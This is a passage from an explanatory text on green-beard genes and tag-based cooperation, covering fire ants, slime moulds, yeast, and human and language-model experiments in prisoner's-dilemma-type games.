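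When r is 0.5, players who help everyone average 0.5 among defectors, so they spread without a tag. Once they fill the population they get 2 each, and a defector gets only 1.5, so defectors cannot return. But a mutant with a new tag that helps only its own kind gets 2 when it meets its own kind and 3 when it meets a resident, an average of 2.5. The residents help it and get nothing back, so it earns more than they do however common it becomes, and it takes over.

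After the takeover, everyone has the same tag and helps, so the total payoff returns to its earlier level. With no outsiders present, players who help regardless of tag score the same as those who check it, and can spread by chance. If they exceed two thirds of the population, a mutant with a new tag can enter in the same way. This is an indirect invasion, made possible by the earlier mutation to helping regardless of tag.

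## Organisms and people: observed recognition and its exploitation

In those simulations, a single mutation could separate a tag from its associated behaviour. Biologists have looked for organisms in which the two are harder to separate. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined the simplest case, the green-beard gene of the previous section, which Richard Dawkins named in *The Selfish Gene* (1976).

### One gene for the mark and the help

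The definition in *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at the expense of others, allows one gene or a set of closely linked genes to produce the mark, the ability to recognise it and the helping behaviour.

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where b is the recipient's benefit, c is the helper's cost, and r is their relatedness. For most genes, r depends on family ties. A green-beard gene directs its carriers' help towards other carriers, so r at that gene is close to 1 even between strangers, and helping can spread whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

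Biologists call a gene that produces the mark without the helping behaviour a falsebeard. It is the biological counterpart of the mimics in earlier sections. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* argues that because of such genes, green-beard altruism should not last long. In *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta*, Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues (2024) recall that Hamilton expected the effect might require "something like a supergene", a block of genes inherited together, which makes it hard for an animal to inherit the mark without the rest.

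### Fire ants that kill unmarked queens

In the invasive American population of the red fire ant, every egg-laying queen in a colony with many such queens carries two versions, B and b, of the gene Gp-9. Females with two copies of b die young. Keller and Ross (1998), in *Selfish genes*, investigated what happens to queens with two copies of B. They took young queens from 37 colonies, kept each one for three days with a small group of workers, returned her to her own colony and watched for five minutes. The table shows how many queens the workers attacked.

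| Age of the queen | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 days | 61% of 90 | none of 275 | none of 5 |
| 11–14 days | 91% of 11 | none of 327 | none of 11 |

In a separate experiment, Keller and Ross let 50 attacks run their course, and every queen was dead within 15 minutes.

The attackers disproportionately carried b. Around attacked queens, 79 per cent of workers had at least one copy, compared with 66 per cent around Bb queens that workers left alone. Bystanders in the samples probably narrowed this gap, because workers packed so tightly around a queen that Keller and Ross could not collect only the attackers. They therefore could not establish whether workers without b ever attack. Carriers were not over-represented among workers that attacked ants of another species, so they were not simply more aggressive.

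Workers seem to rely on smell. Keller and Ross rubbed ten workers against BB queens and ten against Bb queens, then returned them to the colony. Nestmates killed four of the workers rubbed against BB queens and none of the others. Keller and Ross suggest that two odours are involved, one showing that a queen is sexually mature and another showing that she carries b. A worker that had touched a BB queen would smell of a mature queen without the protective odour. Later research cited by Hettesheimer and colleagues found a chemical signal that only queens with b carry.

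The odour is a tag because a queen gives it off whatever she does. Like Handshake, the workers act against outsiders, but they kill them rather than defect. A falsebeard could be a BB queen with the protective odour, or a worker that carries b but spares BB queens. Keller and Ross report no such queen, and in further experiments workers killed every fully mature BB queen. Their samples could not reveal whether such workers exist.

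The b allele does not spread through the whole population, mainly because two copies are lethal. Its success also has causes other than recognition. Gp-9 lies in a supergene, and Hettesheimer and colleagues explain that the version containing b also makes female larvae more likely to become queens. Among fertile adult males from many-queen colonies, more than 83 per cent carried that version, although their mothers should pass it to only half. They tested whether workers selectively killed the other males and found no sign of it. The imbalance was already strong in young pupae. The frequency of this green beard is therefore a poor measure of how much its carriers gain from recognising one another.

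### Slime moulds: a signal and its receptor

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. The starving cells then gather into one body, in which about 80 per cent become spores and 20 per cent die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. When strains mix, one can therefore exploit another by contributing less than its share of cells to the stalk.

Queller, Ponte and colleagues, in *Single-gene greenbeard effects in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, proposed csA, a gene for a protein that makes cells stick together, as a green beard. When they mixed normal cells with cells that lacked the gene, the normal cells sacrificed more. The cells without csA cheat, but they are not falsebeards, because they neither carry the mark nor help. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating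 in Dictyostelium discoideum*, point out that csA does not vary within the species, so it cannot separate kin from strangers, just as a password that every player gives cannot identify a group.

Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues studied a better candidate, a pair of neighbouring genes that vary greatly between strains. The gene tgrC1 produces a signal on the cell's surface, and tgrB1 produces the receptor that responds to a matching signal. Because the signal and receptor come from separate genes, the researchers could remove one and leave the other in place.

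They first gave cells a receptor that is permanently switched on. When mixed with normal cells, these cells gathered in the regions that form the stalk, and the normal cells made 24 per cent more spores than they did on their own. With a second mutation of this type, the figure was 33 per cent. The altered cells did not make significantly fewer spores, so the experiment is clearer evidence that their behaviour helped the normal cells than that it harmed the altered ones.

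Then they built a falsebeard, a cell with the signal but no receptor. The falsebeards mostly stayed out of the stalk when mixed with an equal number of normal cells. They made more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells' spore production fell by 24 per cent. The effect depended on the signal. In the next table, AX4 and QS31 stand for the signals of two incompatible strains, and every mutant lacks the receptor.

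| Mutant's signal | Partner's signal | Did the mutant exploit its partner? |
|---|---|---|
| AX4 | AX4 | yes |
| QS31 | QS31 | yes |
| QS31 | AX4 | no |
| AX4 | QS31 | no |
| none | AX4 | no |

A mutant could therefore exploit only the group whose password it gave, as a mimic does in the repeated game. But this mimic is much weaker than the theoretical one. Less than 3 per cent of its cells became spores when it was alone. Mixed in equal numbers with partners, it harmed them but made no more than half of the spores. When its partners had the permanently active receptor, it produced 1.4 million spores and they produced 3.1 million, so its share of the next generation would fall from 50 to 31 per cent.

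Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues note that none of the sequenced wild strains carries the mutations they made. They suggest that selection removes such cheats whenever the cells develop among their own descendants, where there is nobody to exploit. Mimics in the repeated game also do badly among themselves.

The tgrC1 signal sits on the cell surface, so it is closer to a tag than to an opening move. It comes in many varieties, as in the models with many beard colours. A cell engineered with two sets of signal and receptor cooperates with both groups, as a player with two passwords would.

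### Yeasts that clump

In some strains of brewer's yeast, cells stick together in dense clumps that sink. Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues traced strong clumping to one gene, FLO1, and switched it on in a laboratory strain that normally does not clump (*FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, 2008). The clumping cells survived ethanol about twice as often as loose cells, and survived hydrogen peroxide and an antifungal drug more than 100 times as often. They did no better against freezing and slightly worse against heat.

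Much of this protection comes from the outer cells, which die while shielding the interior. When Smukalla and colleagues sliced clumps after a short chemical treatment, they found dead cells at the edge and living cells inside. The interior cells also seemed hardier themselves, since they survived better than the outer ones even when the researchers cut the clump open before the treatment.

The FLO1 protein binds sugar chains in the wall of another yeast cell. Two cells that make the protein (producers) can bind each other, a producer can bind a non-producer but is not bound in return, and two non-producers do not bind each other. This binding can sort the cells without a separate act of recognition. Smukalla and colleagues report that producers do stick preferentially to one another, regardless of how closely related they are in the rest of their genes.

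Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, measured what non-producers gain and lose in a distant relative of brewer's yeast. Its clumping gene, gsf2, switches on in acid. In normal conditions, cells with the gene switched on grew more slowly than cells without it, but in acid they grew faster. Wu and Han also mixed the two types in equal numbers. After 36 hours, producers made up more than 80 per cent of the cells in clumps and less than 20 per cent of the free-floating cells.

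Many non-producers still ended up inside the clumps when ordinary cells switched on their own gsf2 in response to acid. Non-producers also harmed producers: in acid, producers reached a lower density in mixed cultures than their share of the starting cells would predict. But in a mixture that began with one non-producer for every 100 producers, non-producers stayed at about 1 per cent in normal conditions and became rarer in acid.

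Natural non-producers probably exist too. Wu and Han found a premature stop signal in the gsf2 gene of eight of 36 strains from around the world, which suggests that the gene no longer works in those strains. Like the laboratory non-producers, these strains have lost both the mark and the help, so none of them is a falsebeard.

A falsebeard is harder to build in yeast than in the slime mould, because the same protein serves as both the mark and the help. The closest parallel in the repeated game would be a signal that consists of playing C in every round, so that no strategy could give it without cooperating. Handshake's signal ends after two rounds. Yeast cells can still cheat partially. Both clumping genes contain repeated segments whose number varies between strains, and in brewer's yeast fewer repeats generally mean weaker clumping.

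### Experiments that announce the partner's group

Experimenters can tell people who belongs to which group, then compare how they treat members of their own group and outsiders. Hajikhameneh, Kimbrough and Stoddard (2023), in *Do Individualists and Collectivists Cooperate Differently?*, did this with 192 students at Appalachian State University and Chapman University. Each session had two groups of 12. In half the sessions, group members could chat while solving a picture puzzle. In the other half, they worked alone and were only told which group they were in.

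Everyone then played 16 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner whose group they knew. Another round followed with probability 3/4, for an average of four rounds. The payoffs R, P and S were 40, 25 and 12, and T was either 45 or 65. Before each match, subjects picked a complete strategy from a list of 20, with separate choices for members of their own group and outsiders and for each value of T. The computer played the chosen strategies in about half of the matches, and subjects chose each move themselves in the rest. The published analysis covers the 12,288 choices from the list.

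The first column of figures gives the estimated percentage of subjects who chose each type of strategy in the first match when they were paired with a member of their own group and faced the higher temptation payoff. The other columns give the change in percentage points.

| Type of strategy | Member, T = 65 | Change if the partner is an outsider | Change if T = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 27.4 | +2.1 | −8.1 |
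| Opens with C | 49.0 | −3.0 | +12.9 |
| Forgiving, such as TFT | 17.0 | −1.3 | +7.8 |
| Lenient, which ignores a first defection | 10.5 | −0.6 | +3.4 |

Students favoured their own group, but only slightly. Of the four differences between members and outsiders, only the one for opening with C was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The size of the temptation mattered about four times as much as group membership.

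Subjects were no softer on members of their own group who defected. They chose forgiving and lenient strategies about as often for members as for outsiders, and the differences of 1.3 and 0.6 points are too small to distinguish from chance. They favoured members mainly on the first move, and after that they punished members and outsiders in much the same way. The Collective Strategy also punishes recognised members who defect, but it treats outsiders far worse than these students did.

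The chat made no significant difference to the strategies chosen. Hajikhameneh and colleagues suspect that groups of 12 were too large for a bond to form, since the average subject typed only 2.6 lines. They had also expected people with a more collectivist outlook, measured with a word-pairing test, to favour their group more, but found little sign of it. They describe an earlier experiment by Li and Liu (2017) in which group favouritism was clearer. Subjects were paired either always with members of their own group or always with outsiders, and cooperation with members rose above cooperation with outsiders as the matches went on.

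Groups with a history outside the laboratory showed a much stronger bias. In the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, members of the Ngenika and Perepka peoples, who live about 30 kilometres apart, played a one-off dilemma. Each player received five kina, roughly half a good day's wage. The first player could send any part of it to the second, who could then send some of their own money back, and the experimenter doubled both transfers. When the partner came from the same people, the odds of a larger first transfer were about six times as high, and the odds of a larger return transfer were nearly five times as high.

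Second movers in the experiment adjusted to what they received, from members and outsiders alike. A stingy member got less back than a generous one, but more than an equally stingy outsider. Because each pair played only once, the experiment measures the rules people bring to a first meeting and cannot show how they respond to repeated defection. In the accompanying simulations, generous reciprocity inside the group and grudging reciprocity outside it evolved together reliably only when there was both repeated play within groups and competition between them.

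Neither experiment can show whether people use their opening moves as a code to find like-minded partners. Subjects learned their partner's group before play, so they didn't need a code to identify it, and the students' list of 20 strategies contained no handshake. The matches were also so short that a handshake would have been unprofitable unless many subjects used it. With T at 45, two Handshake players would expect 148.75 points each, while ALLD would expect 120 against Handshake. Against ALLD, Handshake would expect 87 points and ALLD 100. For Handshake to outscore ALLD, 31 per cent of subjects would have to play it with T at 45, and 60 per cent with T at 65. The corresponding figures for TFT are 25 and 39 per cent. A fair test would have to hide the groups, run much longer matches and let subjects choose every move.

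In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told language models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing a model with their own name. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and could put any number into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With two players, each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma with graded moves. In the first two studies the claim about the shared name was false, since GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each pair of instructions. The name shifted average contributions by up to about four points, but the direction depended on the instructions. Three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when told to pursue the common good, and more when told to pursue their own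 payoff. Most differences shrank to less than a point after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the partner's name and no longer asked for reasons. In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4, instructed to pursue the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told about the copies, but only seven of the 12 comparisons across models were statistically significant. Some differences appeared in the first round, before any model had seen a move, so the name acted as a tag and no handshake was needed.

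### Side effects and missing failures

Observation can uncover constraints that a simulation's designer might not think to include. A simulated mimic differs from a member in one or two instructions and is otherwise just as capable. In the slime mould, however, a cell that loses its receptor can hardly make spores on its own, and in the fire ant, the version of the gene that protects a queen kills females that inherit two copies. Side effects like these help determine whether a cheat or a green beard can spread. Observation also measures the size of an effect. A model can assume any degree of favouritism, but the students in the laboratory showed two or three percentage points of it.

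Researchers can rerun a simulation and change one thing at a time. Hammond and Axelrod could remove only the colours from their grid, but nobody can rerun the fire ant's evolution without the odour. Researchers can also count a simulation's failures, as Knight and colleagues could with every run in which a handshake died out. In nature, such failures are hard to find. Keller and Ross point out that a green-beard gene with nothing to hold it back should spread to every member of a species, leaving no unmarked individuals to reveal what it does. A gene that falsebeards destroyed would be just as hard to find. The known cases are therefore mostly those that something has held in balance, and they cannot show how often recognition arises and then collapses.
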